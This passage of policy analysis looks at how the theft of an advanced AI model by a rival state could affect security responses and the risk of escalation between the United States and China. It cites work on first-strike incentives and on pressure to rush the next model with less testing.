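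Tighter security is the simplest response. It protects the next model, so the thief's copy goes out of date, but it slows the owner down. The owner also knows what the stolen model can do, so it can run its own copy on American networks and software to find the flaws the thief's copy would find, and get them fixed. This works even if the owner only suspects a theft, and it could remove much of the thief's advantage against American targets that install fixes quickly. It would do less for other countries unless the United States shared the findings.

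Leaders may respond more dangerously if they come to believe that AI will soon bring a decisive advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe a country that expects to stay behind. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a stronger reason to strike first, while it still can, if they arrive abruptly. Bauschard makes a similar point about American policy, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

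A successful theft could make such an attack less likely, because a country that has caught up has less reason to fear falling behind. But if American leaders believed their lead protected the country and then learned that China had copied the model, they could feel pressure to develop the next one faster, with less testing, or to act against Chinese data centres before the copy was of much use.
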